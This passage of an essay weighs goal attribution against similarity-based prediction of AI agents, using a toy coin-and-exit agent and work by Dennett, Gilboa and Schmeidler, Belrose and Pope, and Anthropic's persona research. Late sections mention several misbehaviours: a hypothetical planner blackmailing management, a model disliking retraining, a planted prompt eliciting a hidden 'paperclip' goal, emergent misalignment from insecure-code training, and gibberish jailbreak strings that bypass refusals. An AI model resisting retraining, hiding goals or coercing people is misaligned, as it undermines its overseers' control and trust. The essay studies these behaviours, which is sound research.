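If the coin has prior $p$ and the exit $1-p$, this gives $k=p\,cc'+(1-p)\,ee'$. A right-hand episode has similarity 1 with itself and $2p-1$ with the new episode. The tangent kernel of network A, the four-parameter network that went to the coin, was $4cc'+ee'$ before training. That is five times $k$ with $p=0.8$, and the trained network's output in the new episode was $2\times0.8-1=0.6$. Nobody gave network A any goals, but on these episodes it behaved like a predictor with prior odds of 4 to 1 for the coin.

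There is also a trivial way to get agreement every time. Let $f(x)$ be what the system does in situation $x$, and set $k(x,x')=f(x)f(x')$. Two situations are then alike exactly when the system does the same thing in both, so the metric's predictions are always correct. This metric is as useless as the reward function that gives 1 to whatever the system does, because writing down either one requires already knowing what the system does. The existence of a translation is therefore not evidence for anything.

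### Reading a kernel as a prior

In the other direction, statisticians have a well-developed theory. Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, require a kernel to be positive definite, a condition that limits which sets of similarities are mutually consistent. Every such kernel is also the covariance of a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at any finite set of points follow a joint normal distribution. The covariance measures how strongly the function's values at two points vary together. On this reading, calling two situations similar means expecting the system to do related things in them before seeing what it does in either.

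One reading treats the unknown function as a draw from the Gaussian process and averages over the functions that remain plausible after seeing the data. The other looks for a smooth function that fits the data well. It uses the kernel to define smoothness and assigns no probabilities to functions. The two readings give the same forecasts if the penalty for roughness matches the assumed noise, an equivalence that Kanagawa and colleagues trace back to 1970. They also stress that choosing a kernel means choosing properties of the functions, such as how smooth they are. Choosing a standard kernel by default is therefore also a choice of prior.

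We can identify the prior in the coin and exit example. When each object must be on the left or the right, the kernel with weights 1 and 0.1 takes only a few values and splits exactly into four parts, each corresponding to one rule.

| Rule | Share of the kernel |
|---|---|
| Always go the same way | 42.5% |
| Go to the coin | 41.0% |
| Go to the exit | 8.4% |
| Go one way if the objects are together, the other way if they are apart | 8.1% |

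(For the kernel to be a covariance in the strict sense, each rule needs its opposite at equal weight, such as "avoid the coin". This leaves every similarity unchanged, and the record rules out the opposites at once.)

The record also excludes the first and last rules, because the agent went both ways while the objects were together. That leaves the coin and the exit at 41.0 to 8.4, or about 4.9 to 1, which gives a forecast of +0.66. The Gaussian process gives the same forecast.

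Yet the weighted average of past moves, with the same kernel, gave +0.947 and odds of 37 to 1. Only the forecaster's use of the similarities changed, so a similarity metric doesn't determine the odds until someone specifies how to use it. The average divides by the total similarity, so a slightly relevant case counts in full if nothing better is available. Kanagawa and colleagues warn readers not to confuse their kernels with the smoothing kernels used for such averages, and confusing them here would cause a large error in the odds.

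### What a kernel forgets

A kernel records how the values at two points vary together, using second moments, which are averages of products of two values. Many different priors have the same second moments. For example, the four rules in the table have the same kernel as a Gaussian process that mixes all four in random amounts, such as 0.3 of "go to the coin" and 0.7 of "go to the exit". The prior over rules is a short list of things an agent might be doing, while the Gaussian process covers a continuum of blends, most of which nobody would call a goal. With forty left-or-right features instead of two, the same split would produce about a trillion rules.

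Whether this matters depends on the evidence. With two goals and a record in which they always agree, the kernel loses nothing. With four goals and three kinds of episode it can lose everything. Suppose a coin, an exit, a lamp and a sign are equally likely to be what the agent is after, it never misses, and the following has happened:

| Episode | On the left | On the right | Agent's move |
|---|---|---|---|
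| Recorded | Nothing | All four | Right |
| First test | Coin, exit | Lamp, sign | Right |
| Second test | Exit, lamp | Coin, sign | Right |
| New | Coin, lamp | Exit, sign | ? |

Of the four possible goals, only the sign was on the side the agent chose in all three earlier episodes, so someone reasoning about goals is certain that the agent will go right. But when the new episode is compared with any one of the earlier episodes, exactly two of the four goals prescribe the same move in both. Every similarity is therefore zero, and so is the kernel forecast, which means it gives no prediction either way. The kernel fails here because it compares situations only in pairs, while identifying the sign as the goal requires all three earlier episodes together.

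Some kernels don't correspond to any prior over goals, however many goals it includes. Suppose goals with 95% of the prior prescribe the same move in situations A and B, and goals with 95% prescribe the same move in B and C. Then goals with at least 90% of the prior prescribe the same move in A and C. In terms of $k$, if two of the similarities are 0.9, the third must be at least 0.8. Now let the coin lie anywhere along a line, and take three equally spaced positions such that neighbours have similarity 0.9. The exponential kernel used so far gives the outer two a similarity of $0.9^4\approx0.66$. A Gaussian process can use this kernel, but no prior over goals that each prescribe "left" or "right" can produce it, because 0.66 is below the minimum of 0.8.

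People's own judgements of similarity can fail more badly, since a person can find A like B and B like C, but A nothing like C. Those judgements may not correspond to any prior.

### Similarity as shared hypotheses

Psychologists arrived at a similar construction while studying how people and animals generalise. In 1987 Roger Shepard asked what a creature should expect after a single experience, such as which other worms a bird should expect to be good after eating one good worm. Across many experiments, willingness to generalise falls off roughly exponentially with distance in a suitably scaled space of stimuli. Shepard explained this by supposing that the good worms occupy some region of the space whose position and size the bird doesn't know. Most of the possible regions that contain the first worm also contain a nearby worm, but few contain a distant one.

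A later Bayesian version drops the requirement that there be a space. Any set of things can be a hypothesis $h$, and the probability that $y$ shares the property found in $x$ is

$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_{h\ni x,\,y}P(h\mid x),$$

the total weight of the hypotheses that include both. If 16 degrees suits a houseplant, 17 probably does too, because the plausible hypotheses are ranges of temperature. If 16 is a winning number in a game built on arithmetic, 64 may be the better bet. Nothing about the numbers has changed except the list of hypotheses. With a suitable choice of settings, this formula has the same form as one of Amos Tversky's models of similarity, which compares the features two things share with the features only one of them has. Each hypothesis plays the part of a feature, and the feature's weight is the hypothesis's probability.

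Goodman held that similarity explains nothing until someone says which features matter. On the Bayesian account, he is right, and the features that matter are those that figure in live hypotheses about the property in question. The prior determines which hypotheses are live.

Unlike a fixed metric, the account also predicts that new examples can make a nearby number less likely to win. Suppose the arithmetic game uses either the 50 even numbers up to 100 or the 7 powers of two, with equal prior odds, and draws its examples at random from the winning set. After the single example 16, the probability that the winning set is the even numbers is about 12%. After 16, 8 and 64, it is less than 0.3%, because three random even numbers are unlikely to all be powers of two. So the chance that 10 is a winner falls as examples accumulate, even though 8 is closer to 10 than 16 is. A forecaster who adds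 up similarities to past winners could reproduce this only by changing the metric with each new example.

That gain depends on how the examples arose. The designer chose the episodes with the coin and the exit without regard to the agent's goal, so the fact that the two objects always appeared together is not evidence for one goal over the other.

Generalisation looks like following a rule when one hypothesis has nearly all the weight, and more like similarity when many share it, because the forecasts then shade off gradually. Critics object that the theory takes the hypotheses as given, when comparing two things can suggest new ones. For example, students counted the prongs in ambiguous drawings differently depending on the neighbouring picture. This matters in practice to a forecaster because a kernel computed from a list of candidate goals takes no account of goals missing from the list.

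### Choosing by cases

Economists have had their own version of the question for more than thirty years. Expected utility theory, the standard model of choice under uncertainty, has an agent list the possible states of the world, give each a probability, and pick the act with the best average result. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1992), in *Case-Based Decision Theory*, proposed a rival description without states or probabilities. The agent remembers cases, each made up of a problem $q$, an act $a$ and a result $r$, and values an act in a new problem $p$ by

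$$U(a)=\sum_{(q,a,r)}s(p,q)\,u(r),$$

where the sum covers the cases in which the agent chose that act, $s$ is similarity and $u$ is utility.

Suppose the agent assigns utility 1 to each of its twenty successful episodes and uses the metric that favours the coin. In the new episode, going right scores $10\times0.6703\approx6.70$ and going left scores $10\times0.0183\approx0.18$, a ratio of 37 to 1. An expected utility maximiser who held odds of 37 to 1 that the reward comes with the coin and not the exit would make the same choice, for an apparently different reason.

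In *Conceptual foundations*, Gilboa and Schmeidler (2001) thought that expected utility theory could probably account for anything case-based theory can explain, given a rich enough set of states and an elaborate enough prior. For example, if someone never chooses certain available acts, an observer can credit her with beliefs that make those acts look bad. Conversely, a case-based agent can simulate an expected utility maximiser if its memory contains enough hypothetical cases. *Expected utility and case-based reasoning* (Matsui, 2000) also examines the relation between the two theories.

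A "rich enough" set of states can be very large, because each state must specify what each move would yield in each episode. Four arrangements of the coin and the exit, two moves and two possible results make $2^8=256$ states. With forty left-or-right features, the number of states has about 660 billion digits. The reverse translation is easy on paper. For each state and each act, we add an imaginary case with the result that the act would have in that state, and set its similarity to the state's probability. The sum is then expected utility. But the memory is now full of cases that never happened, and whoever added them needed a model of the world to know their results.

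Gilboa and Schmeidler argued that the case-based theory is more naturally derived, since it starts from what an agent has experienced. They did not conclude that the two theories are therefore the same. *Theories and cases in decisions under uncertainty* (Gilboa, Minardi and Samuelson, 2020) later combined them in a model of an agent that puts some weight on theories about how the data arise and some on similarity to past cases. Such a model would have little point if translating between the two had no drawbacks.

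The precedent is also limited, because both theories contain a utility function and so attribute a goal to the agent. Case-based theory removes the list of states and the beliefs about them, but keeps the goal. It shows how memory might replace a model of the world, but doesn't show that similarity can replace a goal.

Case-based decision theory describes people fairly well. In *Evaluating Case-based Decision Theory*, Pape and Kurtz (2013) wrote a program that chooses by comparing the current situation with past cases, and gave it a classic set of sorting tasks from psychology. With its settings fitted to the human data, the program reproduced which tasks people find harder and how fast they learn them. Adding up similarities fitted the data better than averaging them. Pape and Kurtz caution that finding a similarity function and a utility function that reproduce someone's choices doesn't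 reveal how that person's mind works.

### The detour

So far every translation has concerned moves the agent had already made. Suppose now that the agent stands in the middle of a corridor, with the coin and the exit both at the right-hand end, as in half the record. A new wall blocks the corridor just to the agent's right, but a passage from the left-hand end loops round to both objects. The agent has never faced a layout like this. Whether it wants the coin or the exit, it should go left if it knows the layout.

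The metric on coin and exit positions forecasts +0.976, which is rightward, into the wall. Adding the wall as a feature leaves the forecast unchanged for any finite weight. No recorded episode had a wall, so the weight shrinks every similarity by the same factor, and the factor cancels when we take the average. If the forecaster uses the kernel in a Gaussian process instead, a heavier weight on the wall pulls the forecast towards zero but can never make it leftward, so at best this kind of similarity gives no prediction of direction.

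The kernel built from goals correctly forecasts the detour for an agent that can plan. Both goals prescribe left here and right in the right-hand episodes, so this episode's similarity is $-1$ to those episodes and $+1$ to the left-hand ones. Under this metric, having the coin and the exit on the right behind a wall is exactly like having them on the left, though no one looking at the episodes would have found them alike. Before the similarity could be calculated, someone had to do the planning needed to compute $f_g(x)$, which meant studying the map, finding the open route and noting that it starts to the left.

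Case-based theory has the same problem more severely if the way round the wall begins with something the agent has never done, such as climbing a ladder. Memory contains no cases of climbing, so the sum is empty and climbing has a value of zero. Going right, which succeeded ten times in otherwise identical episodes, has a value of ten. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1997), in *Act similarity in case-based decision theory*, recognised that giving every untried act a value of zero leads to implausible predictions. For example, a person looking for a house will usually think better of an unfamiliar one if it is in a neighbourhood where she once lived happily. They therefore compare pairs of a problem and an act. Driving on the left in New York, they suggest, may be like driving on the right in London. Similarly, climbing the ladder when there is a wall may be like going right when there isn't.

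They also prove that an observer can recover this kind of similarity from choices. If an agent has at least four acts to choose from and its preferences meet certain conditions, those preferences determine the similarities except for their scale and a shift common to all acts. The main condition is that if the agent would prefer one act to another under each of two histories of results, it would also prefer that act under the two histories combined. But our forecaster can't use the theorem to make a prediction, because it requires the agent's preferences among the acts available *in the new problem*, under every conceivable history. The forecaster would need to know whether the agent would take the ladder before deriving the similarity used to predict that.

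The alternative is to say beforehand what makes such pairs alike, and the obvious answer is that they end in the same place. Let $m(x,a)$ be the outcome expected from act $a$ in situation $x$, let $o_1,\dots,o_n$ be the outcomes of the recorded episodes, and let $\kappa$ measure how alike two outcomes are. Then forecast that the agent will choose the act with the highest

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\kappa\big(m(x,a),\,o_i\big).$$

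Every recorded episode ended at the coin and the exit. Because the ladder leads there and the wall doesn't, this rule predicts that the agent will take the ladder. No metric that compares moves could make that prediction.

But this formula is goal attribution in different notation. The function $m$ is a model of the world, and the sum over $i$ is a reward function, because it gives each outcome a number that the agent is predicted to maximize. The old difficulty also remains, since $\kappa$ has to determine whether the coin or the exit counts for more when they are apart.

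Whether this is still a similarity account depends partly on how broadly we use the word "similarity". *Case-Based Decision Making*, a book chapter on these models, points out that the weights in the theory needn't be similarities. They measure how relevant a past case is, for whatever reason, and the axioms don't require them to be symmetric. If we call any such weight a similarity, every account will count as a similarity account.

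It is more useful to distinguish metrics that a forecaster can apply by comparing the new situation with the old ones from metrics that require solving the agent's problem first. The weights on the coin and the exit are of the first kind. The kernel that equates a walled-off coin on the right with a coin on the left is of the second kind, and so is the outcome metric, since computing $m$ requires finding the route. Similarity-based prediction, as ordinarily practised, is attractive because it needs no model of how the world responds to the agent, and a metric that forecasts the detour loses that advantage. Some metrics fall in between, such as one that looks one step ahead and accounts only for the fact that walking into a wall doesn't move the agent.

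The forecast of a detour can be wrong. Network A, which matches odds of 4 to 1 for the coin in all four arrangements of the two objects, has no input for a wall. Its output in the corridor is $0.8+0.2=+1$, so it walks into the wall. An agent that searches for a route would go left. The two may have behaved identically until then, and a forecaster who had correctly translated network A's weights into a goal would have wrongly predicted that it would go left.

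## Judging whether goals and similarity are two levels of one description

Someone who calls a goal and a similarity metric two levels of one description is claiming more than that their forecasts have agreed so far. Physicists make a similar claim about the temperature of a gas and the motion of its molecules.

The motion of a gas's molecules determines its temperature. Temperature is also a much shorter description, since it is one number instead of a huge list of speeds. Both descriptions give the same answers to what-if questions, such as how heating a sealed tank would change the pressure, though working through the molecules takes much longer. Two indicators can make equally good forecasts without being related in any of these ways. A barometer and a ferry company's list of cancelled sailings might predict storms equally well, but a new timetable would change the list without affecting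 the barometer.

Belrose and Pope accept a version of the first condition for goals. In a footnote to *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, they say that an agent's goal can't change unless its behaviour changes in some possible situation. The record covers very few possible situations, so it can't determine the goal. Networks A and B have the same record, yet one follows the coin and the other follows the exit.

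Even knowing an agent's behaviour in every possible situation may not settle what its goal is. Armstrong and Mindermann's agent that wants the coin always behaves like one that hates coins but does the worst possible job of avoiding them. Belrose and Pope would say this difference has no practical consequences, which is true for a forecaster.

### Three ways to predict a chess computer

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three ways an opponent might predict a chess computer's next move. From the *physical stance*, the opponent uses the laws of nature to trace the effects of each input through the circuits. From the *design stance*, the opponent assumes that the machine works as designed and follows its program's instructions. From the *intentional stance*, the opponent assumes that the machine has certain information and goals, then works out the most reasonable move. By 1971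 the best chess computers were so complex that even their designers could not predict them from the design stance, so treating them as rational opponents was the only practical method.

Each step up, from physical to design to intentional predictions, adds an assumption that can fail. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, gives the example of an alarm clock. Anyone can predict when it will ring from its setting, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. But if someone pumps it full of liquid helium, its behavior can be predicted only from physics. Intentional predictions assume both that the machine works and that it is well designed. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, therefore ranks physical predictions above design predictions, and design predictions above intentional ones, when they disagree, but the more reliable predictions usually take too much calculation to be usable.

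This ranking is a reason to doubt that similarity is the lower level. If it were, a metric's prediction should be correct whenever it conflicts with a goal's. But when an agent that can plan meets a blocked corridor, the metric on coin and exit positions predicts that it will walk into the wall, while the goal, supposedly the higher-level description, correctly predicts that it will go around.

Dennett also gives an example of prediction that doesn't rely on past cases. A mouse can see a cat waiting at one hole and cheese at another. We can predict which way it will go without knowing about maze experiments or any training the mouse has had. He contrasts this with people who behave so irrationally that intentional predictions keep failing. Those who deal with them fall back on the patterns of response they have observed, which he calls a species of design stance. In that case, prediction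 from observed patterns replaces goal attribution because goal attribution has stopped working.

One can make the intentional stance fit anything. Dennett suggests that a lectern might stay where it is because it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there. He dismisses the example because we already knew the lectern would stay still and chose its beliefs and desires to match. The same objection applies to the reward function that gives 1 to whatever a system does.

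A thermostat switches off the boiler when the room is warm enough, but the same device could regulate the water in a tank if someone connected it to different equipment. Nothing inside it determines whether its goal concerns heat or water. As a device gains more ways to sense and act, fewer alternative connections will work, until in practice only one interpretation is left. The facts that determine a goal may therefore lie partly outside the agent. An agent that can only go left or right is much closer to the thermostat than to a person.

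### When is a pattern real?

Dennett counts a pattern in data as real if some description of the data is shorter than a bit-by-bit list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. His example is a picture of 900 black or white dots that form five black bars, with some of the dots changed at random. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, but one could instead send the rule "ten black, ten white" and a list of exceptions. With a quarter of the dots changed, an efficient list of exceptions takes about 725 bits, so using the rule is still shorter. With half of them changed, using the rule saves no bits.

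The agent's behaviour passes this test. Suppose it reached the side with the coin and the exit in 1,800 of 2,000 recorded episodes. Listing its moves one by one takes 2,000 bits, whereas listing the 200 exceptions to "go to the side with both" takes about 930, plus a few more for the rule. But "get the coin" and "reach the exit" have the same 200 exceptions, so counting bits doesn't help choose between them.

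The phrase "get the coin" is short partly because whoever uses it has to do the planning. A similarity metric requires less thought about each new case, but the forecaster has to keep the old cases or a summary of them. Goals are therefore efficient for people, who can already plan, but much less so for a forecaster who would have to build a planner first.

The clearest case of a goal as a higher-level description comes from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off. A cell with exactly three of its eight neighbours on will be on at the next step, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and any other cell will be off. The cells never move, but some patterns travel across the grid, and people have proved that such patterns can form a working computer. On one estimate, a self-copying version would need about 10 trillion cells. Dennett points out that someone who knew such a computer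 was running a chess program could predict its next move by looking for a good one, instead of following trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps.

In this example, the cells determine the player's goal. A description of the goal is much shorter than a description of the cells, and we can use it to predict what the player would do in other positions. The goal description can fail if stray cells drift in and break the machine. The example supports half of the two-level claim, that a goal can describe a mechanism at a higher level, but the mechanism need not compare anything with past games.

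### Two interpreters and no tiebreaker

Dennett thinks that two different descriptions of the same person's goals can both be real patterns. He imagines two interpreters, Brown and Jones, who bet on what Ella will do. They usually agree and are usually right. When they disagree, sometimes Brown wins and sometimes Jones does, and neither can find a pattern in his losses that would improve his account. If Ella orders steak when Brown expected lobster, Brown treats this as noise, as Jones does with his own misses. Dennett thinks no deeper fact makes one account a description of her real beliefs and the other a mistake, and that the choice between them is practical.

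The philosopher Donald Davidson compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which assign different numbers to the same temperature. Dennett rejects the comparison because Brown and Jones place different bets. Converting a metric's weights into odds on a goal is like converting between the two scales, but only as long as both give the same forecasts.

Brown and Jones have watched their disagreements play out many times. The forecaster hasn't, because nobody has yet seen the agent choose between the coin and the exit. Even if the record so far supports two descriptions equally, there may still be a further fact about which one is right.

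A stalemate can also be less stable than it looks. Suppose the coin and the exit are together in 900 of 1,000 episodes, and the agent always goes to both. In the other 100 they are apart, and the agent goes to the coin in 50 and to the exit in 50. "Wants the coin" and "wants the exit" are then each right 95% of the time, but all their mistakes happen when the two are apart. Listing the exceptions to either goal takes about 280 bits, while "goes to both when they are together, and to either one when they are apart" needs only 100 bits to record which one the agent chose each time. Dennett allows that many stalemates will break down like this, and insists only that some need not. A forecaster should check where the mistakes cluster before deciding that nothing could settle the matter.

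### Marr's levels and the history of learning

David Marr, who studied vision, divided the analysis of a brain or computer into three levels. Boza, in *Marr's Levels of Analysis*, reproduces the questions for each. The computational level covers what the goal of the computation is and why it is appropriate. The representational level covers how the system represents its input and output and what procedure connects them, and the implementational level covers how this is physically realised. The three levels match Dennett's stances fairly well.

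In *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) stress that Marr's levels are kinds of analysis, not larger and smaller parts of a system. They also think readers neglect the "why" in the computational level, which depends on the environment. For example, a circuit in the brainstem receives signals about how fast the eye is moving and produces signals about where it should be. It does this by integration, which means adding up velocity over time. This is the right operation because the eye's change of position is its velocity added up over time, so a circuit that did something else would send the eye to the wrong place.

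Asking "why" doesn't help to choose between the coin and the exit. In the recorded episodes, going to either one was appropriate because it took the agent to the right side.

Similarity to past cases has a clear place in this scheme if a program stores its cases and compares each new one with them. The comparison is then the program's procedure, and deleting a case can change its move. Most trained networks don't work like that. If someone copied network A's final parameters into a new program that had never trained on anything, the copy would go to the coin just as A does, and would share A's goal if A has one. But the copy would have no training episodes for its behaviour to resemble. Similarity to training data therefore helps explain how A came to behave as it does, but it isn't a lower-level description of A.

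In *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised* (2012), Poggio, who developed the framework with Marr, proposed adding learning above the computational level, and evolution above that. He argued that someone who knows how a system learns to recognise objects can reproduce the ability in a machine without understanding what the system has learned. On this arrangement, the training history would sit at yet another level, above the goal.

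Poggio printed remarks from two colleagues who disagreed. Joel Leibo couldn't see how anyone could describe a complex system completely at the "learning" level, and thought that adding it would radically change what "level" means. Keith Nishihara suggested that learning has its own theory, algorithms and mechanisms, so it belongs in a separate column with the same three levels. Nishihara's arrangement suits the copied network best. The training history explains how the agent acquired its behaviour and the goal summarises what it does now, so the two explanations needn't conflict. They do compete when someone uses past cases to predict a new one.

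Pillow (2024), a neuroscientist who used to teach the framework, now argues against it, partly because of the rise of deep learning. A trained network may have no procedure between its task and its parameters that anyone can write down. If so, there is no middle level for a metric to belong to.

### Goals as summaries, goals as parts

Belrose and Pope describe two views of what a goal is. According to *goal realism*, a goal is a part of the system that explains the system's behaviour. In an extreme version, the system has a "goal slot", and if its contents were replaced, the same machinery would pursue the new goal. According to *goal reductionism*, which they defend, talking about goals is a way of categorising behaviour. They argue that training gives an AI many habits that different contexts trigger, and people may then summarise these habits by attributing a goal to the AI.

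This is probably the best case for the two-level reading. If the training data show behaviour that people would describe as pursuing a goal, a system that models the data well should behave as if it has a similar goal. We can read the goal from the data instead of guessing at a hidden motive. Belrose and Pope acknowledge that training data may illustrate several conflicting patterns, and that it is an open question which of them prevails in unfamiliar situations, which is the only question in the case of the coin and the exit.

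Belrose and Pope support their view with a debate about frogs. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection can't determine whether a frog aims at flies or at small black dots, because snapping at either catches the same flies. Following the philosopher Alex Rosenberg, Belrose and Pope reply that a frog has no goal with such precise content, and that evolution only had to produce frogs that behave well in situations they are likely to meet. This answers the puzzle about evolution, but someone predicting the frog's behavior still needs to know what it will do when it sees a black dot that isn't a fly.

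Their hospital example is more useful for forecasting. A planning system gets many possible surgical plans from a language model, scores each for the risk of a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the one with the lowest score. Belrose and Pope expect that a wider search would find plans that exploit flaws in the scoring, such as having staff clean the operating room forever instead of operating. A goal realist might say that the system wants to avoid lawsuits and expect it to blackmail the management into cancelling every operation. The score is inside the system and guides its choice, but calling it the system's goal would lead to bad predictions.

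John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objected in the comments that one could reduce goals to a mechanism inside the system instead of to behaviour. He also pointed out that evolution shaped organisms as wholes and still produced distinct organs, so training a network as a whole doesn't rule out a separate part that handles goals.

His main argument is that networks generalise because training favours compact solutions, and that the same pressure would favour general-purpose search, a procedure that can take a description of a problem and solve it. A maze with 40 places where there may or may not be a wall has about a trillion possible layouts. A table with the right first move for each layout would need a trillion entries, while a program that searches for a route fits on a page. An agent trained on enough of these mazes would be under pressure to search, but for an agent that has only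 seen two layouts, a table is shorter than a search program.

Wentworth says that nobody yet understands search well enough to define it rigorously, and he doubts, with low confidence, that internal search is the compact solution for current types of network. One of the essay's two authors replied that much talk of internal search is incoherent, and that where it makes sense, networks are biased either against search or towards harmless kinds of it. The disagreement is partly empirical. If a network contains a search procedure that people can find and redirect, realists can identify a mechanism behind the goal, and the goal is more than a summary of past behaviour.

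### Expecting more of the same

Rohin Shah prefers to avoid the word "objective" and to state a prediction and the reason for it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts the development of AI, replied in 2023 that, by the same argument, we could not say that people have goals, which he found absurd. Theories about people's motives often predict their behaviour well. He saw this as some evidence that such theories will work for advanced AI, since humans are also large neural networks that learn varied tasks in varied environments.

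Shah agreed that nobody should give up talking about human goals, but said that taking them too literally leads to bad predictions. Someone who says that Alice wants to advance her career doesn't mean that she cares about nothing else, and listeners understand this. People also have long experience of each other, and can look at their own minds for clues about other people's. Neither source of evidence is available for a new kind of AI. Kokotajlo was willing to add the same unstated caveats to an AI's goals, and thought the usual arguments about misaligned AI would still hold.

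Kokotajlo then asked whether we should also avoid attributing goals to aliens who landed yesterday, or to octopuses that a cult had bred for intelligence for a century. Shah said yes, though with the octopuses there could be a lot of experience to go on. He granted that if all we knew was that such creatures had done X, we would probably expect them to keep doing X, and that this looks much like saying they have the goal of X. He thought the main difference was that he would be far less certain than Kokotajlo.

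The size of that concession depends on what X is. More of the same takes the agent into the wall if X is "going right when both objects are on the right", but around the wall if X is "ending up at the coin and the exit". Someone who describes past behaviour by its outcomes has already attributed a goal, even without using the word. For language models, *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* is closer to Kokotajlo's position and defends the intentional stance as the best tool available for explaining what they do.

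### Resemblance to a character

The most developed proposal between the two methods is Anthropic's *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026). It starts from the fact that a language model first learns to continue text written by and about many kinds of people. To continue a story well, the model has to represent the characters' beliefs and desires. Further training then refines one character, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with it. Marks and colleagues attribute goals to the Assistant but are much more wary of attributing them to the network that produces it.

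To apply the behavioral selection model, we work out which motives earn reward. To apply the persona model, we work out what sort of character would give a particular answer to a particular prompt, and predict that training on the answer will make the Assistant more like that character. Suppose there are three candidate characters: a helpful one that inserts security flaws into code unasked 1% of the time, and a malicious one and a careless one that each do so 24% of the time. If the user asks for flawed code, all three are equally likely to supply it.

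| Character | Before training | After unrequested flaws | After requested flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 96% | 50% | 96% |
| Malicious | 2% | 25% | 2% |
| Careless | 2% | 25% | 2% |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the model explains emergent misalignment and why changing the prompt to request insecure code can prevent it. Insecure code and hostile remarks have little in common as text, but they count as similar because a malicious person is likely to produce both. This measure of similarity resembles the kernel built from goals, except that the candidates come from human writing and the forecaster doesn't have to list them all.

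Once the character is fixed, the predictions look like ordinary goal attribution. If Claude prefers not to answer harmful requests, Marks and colleagues expect it to also dislike being retrained to answer them. Resemblance can even supply a goal that training never rewarded. When they started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a statement that it should hide its secret goal, the model went on to write that the goal was making paperclips, a stock example from stories about dangerous AI.

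Marks and colleagues don't know how complete the model is. On one view, the network is like an operating system that runs the character and has no aims of its own. On another, it is an alien agent that only plays the character. They also describe a case where two explanations fit the same behaviour. A network can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. After training, it denies knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. Alice may be lying, or the network may switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up, in which case no character is lying. An examiner could ask about the 2024 Olympics and the 2022 World Cup in the same message. A lying Alice would know the World Cup result and Bob wouldn't, but the test would fail if the network switched characters halfway through its answer.

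Some results count against the view that the network has no preferences apart from those in the character's lines. Marks and colleagues wrote the start of a user's message that offered Claude Sonnet 4.5 a task it likes if a coin landed heads and one it dislikes if it landed tails. They then let the network finish the user's sentence. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Before its further training, the network usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability across variants of the experiment. The Assistant's preferences may have influenced text outside its own lines, or the network itself may have acquired them. Either way, a forecaster who attributes goals only to the Assistant could miss an effect like this.

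### Change a belief, a means or a surface feature

A forecaster can choose between the descriptions by changing one thing at a time and seeing which one needs rewriting. Suppose the coin and the exit are both on the right, as they are in half the record.

An experimenter can change the agent's belief by letting it discover beforehand that the passages now cross over, so that the left one leads to the right-hand room. If the agent is pursuing either object, it should take the left passage, while an identical agent that hasn't learned this should still take the right one. Blocking the corridor and providing a ladder changes the means. Dennett explains why this matters with Martians who can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he phones in an order. Unless they see that many other movements would have placed the same order, they have missed a real pattern. Repainting the walls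 changes a surface feature, which should make little difference if the goal description is right. *Real Patterns* gives a similar example, in which the colour of a "Free Lunch" sign affects the size of the crowd less than whether passers-by can read it.

| System | Passages cross over | Corridor blocked | Walls repainted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that searches for a route | Takes the left passage | Climbs the ladder | Goes as before |
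| Network A | Goes right | Walks into the wall | Goes as before |
| Program that matches whole screens | Goes right | Walks into the wall | May change direction |

For the agent that searches, the forecaster only has to update the beliefs it attributes to the agent, and the goal stays the same. The similarity metric on coin and exit positions, however, has to be rewritten after each of the first two changes. For network A, the goal needs exceptions. A forecaster should try all three changes, because repainting alone would have made A look like an agent with a goal, since paint isn't among its inputs.

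Shah's tic-tac-toe lookup table shows that a goal can still describe a system after one change but may not after another. If someone reverses the rules, "get three in a row" still describes the table's moves. If someone glues a square shut, the table may keep choosing that square, while a player that searches will look for another move. The table determines the goal, and the goal is much shorter than the table, so the two-level reading holds as long as every square is open.

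Both descriptions could still hold after every change if the similarity metric compared the internal states of an agent that plans. Just before it moves, such an agent might represent "both objects on the right, behind a wall" in nearly the same way as "both objects on the left". Similarity between these states would predict the detour, and the goal would summarise those similarities at a higher level, so the two would be levels of one description. But the forecaster couldn't have chosen this metric by looking at the episodes, and would have to run the agent to measure it.

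The evidence from language-model assistants is mixed. Changing what they believe often has the effect that a character description predicts. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, though its training included no examples of anyone doing this. Tests that change whether an action still serves a goal give weaker support. In some runs, GPT-OSS-20B still picked up keys after researchers had removed the door they opened. The effects of surface features are the hardest to explain with a character description. Strings of near-gibberish can make a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse, and it is hard to think of a character whom such a string would persuade. Marks and colleagues suspect that these strings exploit faults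 in the network that distort its portrayal of the Assistant. If so, a forecaster needs a lower-level description of the network to predict their effects.
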